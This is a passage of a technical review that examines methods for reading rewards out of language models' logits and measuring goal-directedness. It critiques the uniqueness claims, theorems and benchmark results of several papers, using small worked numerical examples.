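Headlines and other texts with tight length limits come closer to a second environment, but the analyst would have to assume that their writers have the same reward as writers of longer texts. Agents that use tools offer a better opportunity. If an assistant's search tool became more reliable, the change in the assistant's behaviour could help separate the reward for searching from the value of the pages it finds.

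### Measuring how much a goal predicts

The question of whether a goal exists can give way to a question of degree. MacDermott and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a proposed utility function and the soft-optimal policies for it at every level of competence. A number β sets the level, from always choosing the best action, through random choice, to always choosing the worst. MEG uses the level that predicts the system best and subtracts the score of random guessing:

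MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k) ) ]

The expectation is over the system's actual behaviour, and k is the number of available actions.

In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction uses β = log 2 and has an average log-probability of −0.50. Uniform guessing has an average of −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

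Because MEG fits β to the behaviour, doubling the utility does not change the score. If β were fixed, doubling the utility would raise the average log-probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, although the mouse's goal would be the same.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they made more of the agent's actions random, MEG fell towards zero, both for the true reward and for the best utility function that a small neural network could find over the agent's positions. When they enlarged the goal area, MEG for the true reward also fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

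These low scores were possible because the utility function depended on positions and not directly on actions. If it can depend directly on actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful.

The four strings illustrate the problem. The table gives the MEG of a model that matches the data exactly, for utility functions that depend on different features of the string.

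| What the utility can depend on | MEG |
|---|---|
| Whether the string starts with "a" | 0.020 |
| Whether the string ends with "a" | 0.082 |
| Whether the string is aa | 0.144 |
| Anything about the string | 0.166 |

The last figure is log 4 minus the entropy of the data, so it measures only how predictable the strings are. Any model that always wrote the same string, even a meaningless one like ba, would get the maximum score of log 4 = 1.386. The other three figures are more informative, because each of those goals could have scored zero. An interest in aa alone accounts for 87% of the predictable pattern.

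One of the paper's theorems strengthens this point. If a decision affects a later outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. A language model affects its readers only through its text, so its goal-directedness score for the prompt and text together is at least as high as its score for persuading readers, informing them or having any other effect on them. A high score for text therefore doesn't show which of these goals the model has, if any.

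Measuring a model against outcomes outside its text, such as whether readers change their minds, would be more informative. But the analyst has to choose the right outcomes, since a low score may only mean that the measurement left out the real goal. MacDermott and colleagues also note that maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) can only be measured if one can run different policies in the environment, may take too much computation in large problems, and can change with the situation. They suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, because a true goal should still predict behaviour in new conditions.

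Another way to avoid the trivial result is to penalise complicated utility functions. The reward log π does badly by that standard, because writing it down takes as much information as writing down the policy it is supposed to explain.

### A claim of uniqueness

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) claim in *LC-ERD* that the reward implied by a language model is unique. Their method uses rewards computed from a model's own logits to train it to reason. In an appendix, they accept that potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged, but argue that the softmax removes this freedom in the reward because it normalises over the vocabulary at every step. The implied reward would then be the "unique minimal-norm reward" that fits the data.

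Even after normalisation, two networks with identical probabilities can imply different rewards. As in the four-string example, adding the same constant to all the logits at a prefix changes the implied reward but not the probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a free parameter.

The appendix also never minimises a norm. Minimising one could select a single reward, but which reward it selected would depend on the norm. For the four strings, the first column of figures below repeats the reward that the squared penalty selected earlier, which has the smallest average square over the letters in the data. The second column gives the reward with the smallest sum of squares when each of the six possible choices counts equally.

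| Letter | Smallest average square in the data | Smallest sum of squares over all choices |
|---|---|---|
| a, first | 0.130 | 0.037 |
| b, first | −0.194 | −0.037 |
| a, after a | 0.398 | 0.823 |
| b, after a | −1.212 | −0.786 |
| a or b, after b | −0.194 | −0.019 |

Both rewards reproduce the frequencies exactly. Each minimal-norm rule gives a unique reward, but the two rewards differ. The reward is therefore unique only once the analyst chooses a rule, and the strings give no reason to choose one over the other.

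Chen and colleagues also argue that the implied reward converges to the true reward that generated the corpus if the network can represent any Q-function and training reaches the optimum. Even under those assumptions, only the probabilities have to converge. If the writers' true reward were 0 for the first letter, a network whose logits were log π would match the probabilities of their text exactly but give a first "a" a reward of −0.511 instead of 0.

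The appendix describes the implied reward as capturing the logical consistency of the training data. But the same derivation would produce a reward from randomly shuffled sentences, which have no such consistency. The main text more cautiously describes the reward computed from the logits as "blind to structural logic", because it mainly measures statistical likelihood, and adds a correction based on sampled solutions that passed a check.

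The method doesn't need a unique reward. When Chen and colleagues add their correction, the soft values cancel, and so does any arbitrary shift in the logits. This leaves the base model's log-probability for each token, plus a term for how far the current policy departs from the checked solutions.

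## Rewards read out of trained language models

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Imitation* each read a reward out of a trained model, train on it and report improvements. These results seem to conflict with the objection that a recovered reward explains nothing. If the reward in a model's logits is only the model's own probabilities in another form, training the model on that reward should not improve it.

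### Training a model on its own log-probability

A model π is soft-optimal for the reward log π, so training it on that reward at temperature 1 starts at the maximum, where the expected gradient is zero. Computing the reward from the logits adds the same V(x) to the total reward of every response to a prompt x, so the model is still at the maximum and the expected gradient is still zero.

The outcome changes if the entropy bonus has a weight other than 1. At temperature β, the soft-optimal distribution is

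p(y | x) = π(y | x)^(1/β) / Z(x)

At β = 0.5, this squares each response's probability and rescales the results. For the four strings, the squares are 0.25, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 0.34, so the probability of aa rises from 0.5 to 0.735. This is called sharpening. Sampling each token at a low temperature is similar but gives a different distribution.

| String | Original model | Whole string at temperature 0.5 | Each letter at temperature 0.5 |
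|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.666 |
| ab | 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| ba | 0.2 | 0.118 | 0.154 |
| bb | 0.2 | 0.118 | 0.154 |

Letter-by-letter sampling chooses the first letter using only 0.6² and 0.4², so it starts with "a" 69% of the time. Sharpening whole strings raises this to 76%, because most of the probability after "a" falls on one string, while the probability after "b" is evenly split. As the temperature approaches zero, the two methods can produce different strings. If aa, ab and ba had probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, choosing the more likely letter each time would start with "a" and produce a string with probability 0.3, while sharpening whole strings would produce ba, which has probability 0.4.

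Finding a language model's most probable complete response requires a search over continuations. Sharpening the model with reinforcement learning adds no data, but it can do some of that search in advance and store the results in the network's weights.

Sharpening improves a model if its more probable responses are also better, as they may be in mathematics. If each token of a 1,000-token solution has a 1% chance of introducing an error, sampling each token at temperature 0.6 lowers that chance to about 0.05%, but 38% of solutions still contain an error. Further sharpening would remove most of these errors.

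Sharpening can also make a well-calibrated model worse. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.9, split evenly over 30 wordings at 0.03 each, and gives a false statement a probability of 0.1 in a single wording. At temperature 0.5, the false statement's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.27, and at temperature zero the model always makes the false statement.

Length causes a similar problem. Suppose a model gives a short refusal 1% of the time and otherwise writes one of a vast number of long answers, each with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. Squaring the probabilities gives the refusal a weight of 10⁻⁴ and all the long answers together about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the sharpened model almost always refuses.

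Other changes also move training away from its starting point, because they add something that the original distribution over responses does not contain. One can subtract a second model's log-probabilities from the reward, train a different network on the reward, or replace the response's log-probability with the model's answer to a question about the response.

### An endogenous reward

Li and colleagues (not the team that learned rewards from SFT data in 2024) call the reward in a model's logits "endogenous". They treat the logits as a soft Q-function and apply the inverse soft Bellman map at temperature α. They aim to rank responses and don't claim to recover the true reward for each token, since they acknowledge that many rewards lead to the same policy. V(x) is the same for two responses to one prompt, so their reward is higher for the response with the higher log-probability.

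RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the reward read out of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and of a generative verifier, which prompts the same model to say whether each response is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
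| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that their endogenous reward can surpass reward models trained on human preferences, but it leads the better of the two such models in the table by only 0.1 points, which is too little to support that conclusion. Its four subject scores average 71.5, while its scores for easy, normal and hard pairs average 70.2. These two averages agree for the trained models, so the discrepancy suggests an error in the figures. The endogenous reward's strong result is in chat. It trails both trained models in maths and code, and does no better than guessing on hard pairs.

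This test also does not show what likelihood training alone provides. *Beyond Imitation* points out that the work often uses instruction-tuned models. Qwen's developers had trained this model on preferences as well, so its log-probabilities already reflected judgements of which responses are better.

The reward also changes with the system prompt. Li and colleagues used four system prompts, for academia, business, literature and art, and entertainment, and scored preference data from each field under every prompt. Each prompt gave the highest accuracy on its own field. On the academic data, accuracy was 76.9% with the academic prompt and 32.0% with the literary one. This fits the view that the reward measures how likely a response is in a given context, because changing the prompt changes the context and therefore the ranking of responses.

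Li and colleagues describe the generative verifier as a special case of their reward, in which the prompt includes the question and answer and the response is the single word "Yes". But the two are very different training signals, because a model's probability of saying "Yes" to an answer need not match its probability of writing that answer. Training on the verifier's reward can therefore change the model even at temperature 1, and it could help if the model judges answers better than it writes them.

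Distillation also avoids the fixed point. Li and colleagues suggest training a small student model on a large teacher's endogenous reward. At temperature 1, the student minimises its divergence from the teacher. The reward is informative because the student starts out different from the teacher.

### Better mathematics from the model's own reward

In their main training experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset, using a frozen copy of the same model to provide the reward. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Gains on individual benchmarks ranged from 1.4 points on AIME 2024 to 10.7 points on Minerva, where the score rose from 12.1 to 22.8.

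The objective helps explain why training changed the model at all. It included a penalty of weight 0.01 for moving away from a reference model. If the reference model is the frozen copy and the reward is on its original scale, the exact optimum is proportional to π¹⁰¹, a distribution so sharp that the model would almost always write its most probable solution. Real training moves the model in this direction but stops well short of the optimum.

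In Li and colleagues' example, the original model fails to solve a problem and drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. Sharpening could produce this improvement by making such detours less likely. The paper tests the models at a temperature of 0.6. It does not compare the trained model with the original at lower temperatures, or with a search for the original's most probable solutions, so we cannot tell how much training achieved beyond what a change in sampling would have.

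Li and colleagues also warn about self-reinforcing bias, in which the model rewards itself for statements that fit its learned patterns but are false or harmful. To give a sense of scale, sharpening at temperature 0.5 turns a 60–40 preference between two responses into 69–31, and removing the entropy bonus turns it into 100–0.

### From quadratic to linear error

Li and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the improvement. Suppose an expert is soft-optimal for an unknown true reward. Let H be the length of a response and ε the largest error in the model's log-probability for any token in any context. The theorem bounds how far each policy's expected true reward falls below the expert's. The bound grows with H²ε for the original model and with Hε for a policy trained on the endogenous reward. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding errors, which they say reinforcement learning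 corrects.

The linear bound follows from the assumptions. The theorem drops the entropy bonus from the reinforcement learning step, so the new policy always writes the original model's most probable response. When α = 1, a response's true reward is its log-probability under the expert plus a constant for the prompt, because the expert is soft-optimal. The model's log-probability for the response differs from the expert's by at most Hε. Since no response is more probable under the model than the new policy's, the new policy's reward can fall short of the expert's only through these errors. The shortfall is at most 2Hε, with up to Hε from the model's error on the new policy's response and up to Hε from its errors on the expert's responses.

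This argument does not depend on compounding errors. Suppose the model matches the four-string data exactly, so ε is zero, and the true rewards for aa, ab, ba and bb are log 5, 0, log 2 and log 2. The expert's expected reward is 1.082. The new policy always writes aa and gets an expected reward of 1.609, entirely because it never writes the three lower-reward strings that the expert sometimes writes.

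Whether this is an improvement depends on why the expert's responses vary. The theorem assumes that the expert maximises reward plus entropy, but it compares the policies on reward alone. If we include entropy, the expert scores 1.082 + 1.221 = 2.303, and the new policy still scores 1.609. Under the theorem's measure, variety lowers the expert's score, and more frequent responses count as better. This is often reasonable in mathematics, where people make many different mistakes but converge on the same answer. It is less plausible for poetry, where an unusual line may be better than a common one.

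A smaller upper bound also does not guarantee a better policy. Suppose the expert chooses answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, while the model chooses A 45% of the time and B 55%. Let the true reward be the expert's log-probability plus 1, which is 0.489 for A and 0.084 for B. Both values lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires of each token's reward. After reinforcement learning, the model always chooses B, so its expected reward falls from 0.266 to 0.084. This case satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, but training made the model worse by sharpening its mistaken preference for B.

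The bound is also useful only if the probabilities are extremely accurate. The reward is at most 1 per token, so a response of 1,024 tokens, the maximum length in the experiment, can receive at most 1,024 in total. At α = 1, the bound of 2Hε reaches this total when ε is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability that is wrong by a factor of about 1.65. An error of that size on a single token, in any possible context, is enough to make the guarantee useless.

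A companion theorem bounds the error in predicting which of two responses people prefer. It assumes that preferences depend on the same reward that governs the expert's writing. Under this assumption, at α = 1, someone who writes aa 50% of the time and ba 20% of the time should prefer aa in 71% of comparisons. But people may often write a cliché and still prefer a more original sentence when they see both. The theorem's bound of αHε/2 is an even greater limitation, because with 1,024 tokens it is uninformative once ε exceeds 0.002.

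Li and colleagues note that repeating the procedure gives no further gain, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward in its own logits. This holds when training omits the entropy bonus and reaches the exact optimum. With a temperature of 0.5, each repetition would square the probabilities again. The probability of aa would rise from 0.5 to 0.735 and then to 0.950, although no repetition would add new information.

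### Subtracting a half-trained model

*Beyond Imitation* uses a different reward. Its method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, saves a copy of the model halfway through supervised fine-tuning and rewards each token by

log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

where π_SFT is the fully fine-tuned model and π_half is the saved copy. A token earns a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more probable. The fine-tuned model then writes its own responses and learns from the rewards of their tokens.

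The experiments started from four pretrained models without instruction tuning, so they test likelihood training more cleanly than the RM-Bench results do. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a dataset of prompts and responses written by language models, and used the same prompts for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with those of the fine-tuned model, and ties counted as half a win. The table gives win rates in per cent. The last column shows the range across the same three benchmarks when the reward was log π_SFT alone.

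| Pretrained model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA prompts | Without the half-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 46.0–49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 44.9–46.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 40.3–44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 58.9 | 66.8 | 48.1–50.6 |

The method also raised scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversations, by between 0.22 and 0.46 points.

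The last column is the most informative for the objection. The paper's theory identifies log π_SFT, up to potential shaping, as a reward for which the fine-tuned model is soft-optimal. Training on that reward did not help and usually made results worse. The researchers attribute this to length. Every token's log-probability is zero or negative, so the model can raise its total reward by stopping early. Their proof assumes that the end-of-response token is at least as probable as any other next token, but the earlier refusal example shows that sharpening can favour short responses even when they are rare.

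The half-trained model's log-probabilities sum to log π_half(y | x), which varies between responses. Subtracting them therefore changes which responses are best, so the reward that worked is no longer a shaped version of log π_SFT.

If the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model has weight λ, the optimum is proportional to

π_SFT(y | x) × ( π_SFT(y | x) / π_half(y | x) )^(1/λ)

At λ = 1, this repeats the change in log-probability from the second half of fine-tuning. Suppose the half-trained model gave aa, ab, ba and bb probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25, and the finished model matches the data at 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The optimal policy then gives them probabilities of 0.517, 0.186, 0.149 and 0.149. The probability of ab rises most because it doubled during the second half of fine-tuning. With a very small λ, the optimal policy would generate only ab, the rarest string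 in the data.

The experiments used a penalty weight of 0.00001. If the penalty is relative to the fine-tuned model, the exact optimum would repeat the change 100,000 times. The reported gains must therefore depend on training stopping long before reaching that optimum.

The gains are still real under this interpretation. The half-trained copy adds information that the finished model's probabilities lack, namely the direction in which fine-tuning was changing the model. The results suggest that going further in that direction improves responses. They also fit the finding that a copy saved near the middle of fine-tuning works best. The researchers suggest that an early copy is too weak a comparison, while a late one is too similar to the finished model to give a clear signal. A useful control would extrapolate the two models' next-token probabilities directly during sampling, without reinforcement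 learning. If this worked as well, describing the method in terms of rewards would add little to the explanation.

### What the token rewards contribute

*Beyond Imitation* emphasises that its reward is dense, meaning every token receives one. In one example, the paper changes a multiplier in a correct answer about overtime pay from 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens barely changed. This is a single hand-edited example, and the fine-tuned model would probably give the wrong digit a low probability anyway.

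To test whether dense rewards help, the researchers compared their method with a version that gave the whole reward at the end of the response. The dense version had the higher win rate on every model and benchmark. The gap was usually below 6 points, but on Mistral it was between 10 and 15.

Both versions give every response the same total reward, so they have the same optimum. They also have the same expected gradient. The rewards earned before a token do not depend on that token, so including them in its score adds noise but no bias. The advantage of dense rewards here is therefore less noisy learning, which can matter a great deal in practice. This advantage is not evidence that the token rewards identify the demonstrator's reasons.

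Another comparison is harder to interpret. The researchers report a variant that uses the raw reward, with the soft values left in, and it won 52% to 64% of comparisons. According to their appendix, this reward has the same expected gradient as log π_SFT, yet log π_SFT alone won only 40% to 51%. The variant with soft values may also have subtracted the half-trained model, although its description does not mention this. Otherwise, noise or details of the optimiser must explain the large difference.

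The paper also gives a condition under which a gain on the extracted reward guarantees a gain on the true reward. The gain on the extracted reward must exceed 2H times the largest difference between the two rewards for any token, where H is the response length in tokens. If the true reward is log π_SFT, the difference for a token is the absolute value of its log-probability under the half-trained model. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the least probable token has a log-probability of −10.8 or lower. For responses of 1,024 tokens, the guarantee requires a gain of more than 22,000, so it doesn't apply to any realistic training run.

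### The stability theorem

*Beyond Imitation* also argues that a reward read from a fine-tuned model can be more stable than the model's policy. The argument relies on the paper's theorem that bounds the reward error by the policy error divided by μ, the curvature of the reward penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so the theorem does not cover it.

Adding a penalty does not fix the argument. The proof compares the best reward for the current policy with the reward at the solution. The best reward is the one that most favours the demonstrator over the policy after subtracting the penalty. At the solution, the proof assumes that the policy visits every prefix and token exactly as often as the demonstrator. Every reward then scores the two equally on average, so the best reward is the one with the smallest penalty.

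For a squared penalty, that reward is zero everywhere, whatever the demonstrations are. The theorem therefore shows that, as the policy approaches the demonstrator's, the best reward approaches one that contains no information about the demonstrator.

Suppose, for example, that the demonstrator produces a single token, choosing A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the model's probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. With the penalty (μ/2)r², the best rewards are 0.05/μ for A and −0.05/μ for B. As the model's probabilities approach the demonstrator's, both rewards shrink towards zero, while the model's log-probabilities approach log 0.8 = −0.223 and log 0.2 = −1.609.

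The reward in Dense-Path REINFORCE is the difference between two models' log-probabilities. The method never computes the reward in the theorem, although the paper uses the same symbol for both. A bound on one reward does not imply a bound on the other, so support for the method has to come from the experiments.

### Rewards that follow the wording

A reward read from log-probabilities may also depend too heavily on the particular words in a response. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by comparing two kinds of reward model. The implicit kind scores a response by β log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is the model before training. The explicit kind adds a linear layer that turns the network's internal representation of the whole response into a score. Both kinds started from the same language models and used the same preference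 data and loss.

One experiment used questions that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four agreeing responses and four disagreeing ones, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still had perfect accuracy, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models almost always preferred disagreement when the wording was new.

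Razin and colleagues explain this reversal by analysing one training step. An implicit model raises the reward of a response by raising the probabilities of its tokens. Because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1, other tokens that would fit there become less likely, often including those a paraphrase would use. Lowering the token probabilities of a rejected response can likewise raise the reward of its paraphrases. An explicit model has no such trade-off between tokens. If its internal representations of two paraphrases are similar, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

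The pattern also appeared with ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy averaged over six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Reworded or translated responses | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 0.971 | 0.972 |
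| Mathematics | Other mathematics data | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

After training on chat, however, the implicit models were better at judging mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

They also tested the idea that implicit models struggle because they have to generate good responses as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, but never generated a correct route.

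This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model, not on how high it is. If the reference model produced a correct route once in 10²⁰ attempts, a model that did so 2.7 times as often could still score every correct route above every incorrect one by a margin of β. This finding limits Swamy and colleagues' argument that learning a reward first helps because judging responses is simpler than writing them. Razin and colleagues accept that this may affect the quality of the final policies, but not that it explains why implicit reward models rank responses less accurately.

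The tree of prefixes is part of the problem. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that when each token fully determines the next state, even a small rewording leads to states the reward model has probably never seen. They suggest this helps explain why minor edits can change reward scores so much. The explicit models in the paraphrase experiment were tested on the same new states and still ranked the responses perfectly, so the tree alone does not cause the failure. How a network generalizes between states also matters.

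The results of Razin and colleagues do not transfer directly to the endogenous reward, because their implicit models were trained on preferences. Likelihood training has no rejected responses to push down, so it may not produce the same reversal. But it still raises the probability of particular words at the expense of alternatives, and a sum of log-probabilities still gives a lower score to a statement with many equally good wordings, because the probability is split among them. Wulfmeier and colleagues hope that rewards extracted through IRL will be more robust, but they report correlations for responses to the kinds of prompts used in training, not for paraphrases. A direct test would reword both responses in each RM-Bench pair and check whether a model trained only by likelihood still ranks them in the same order.
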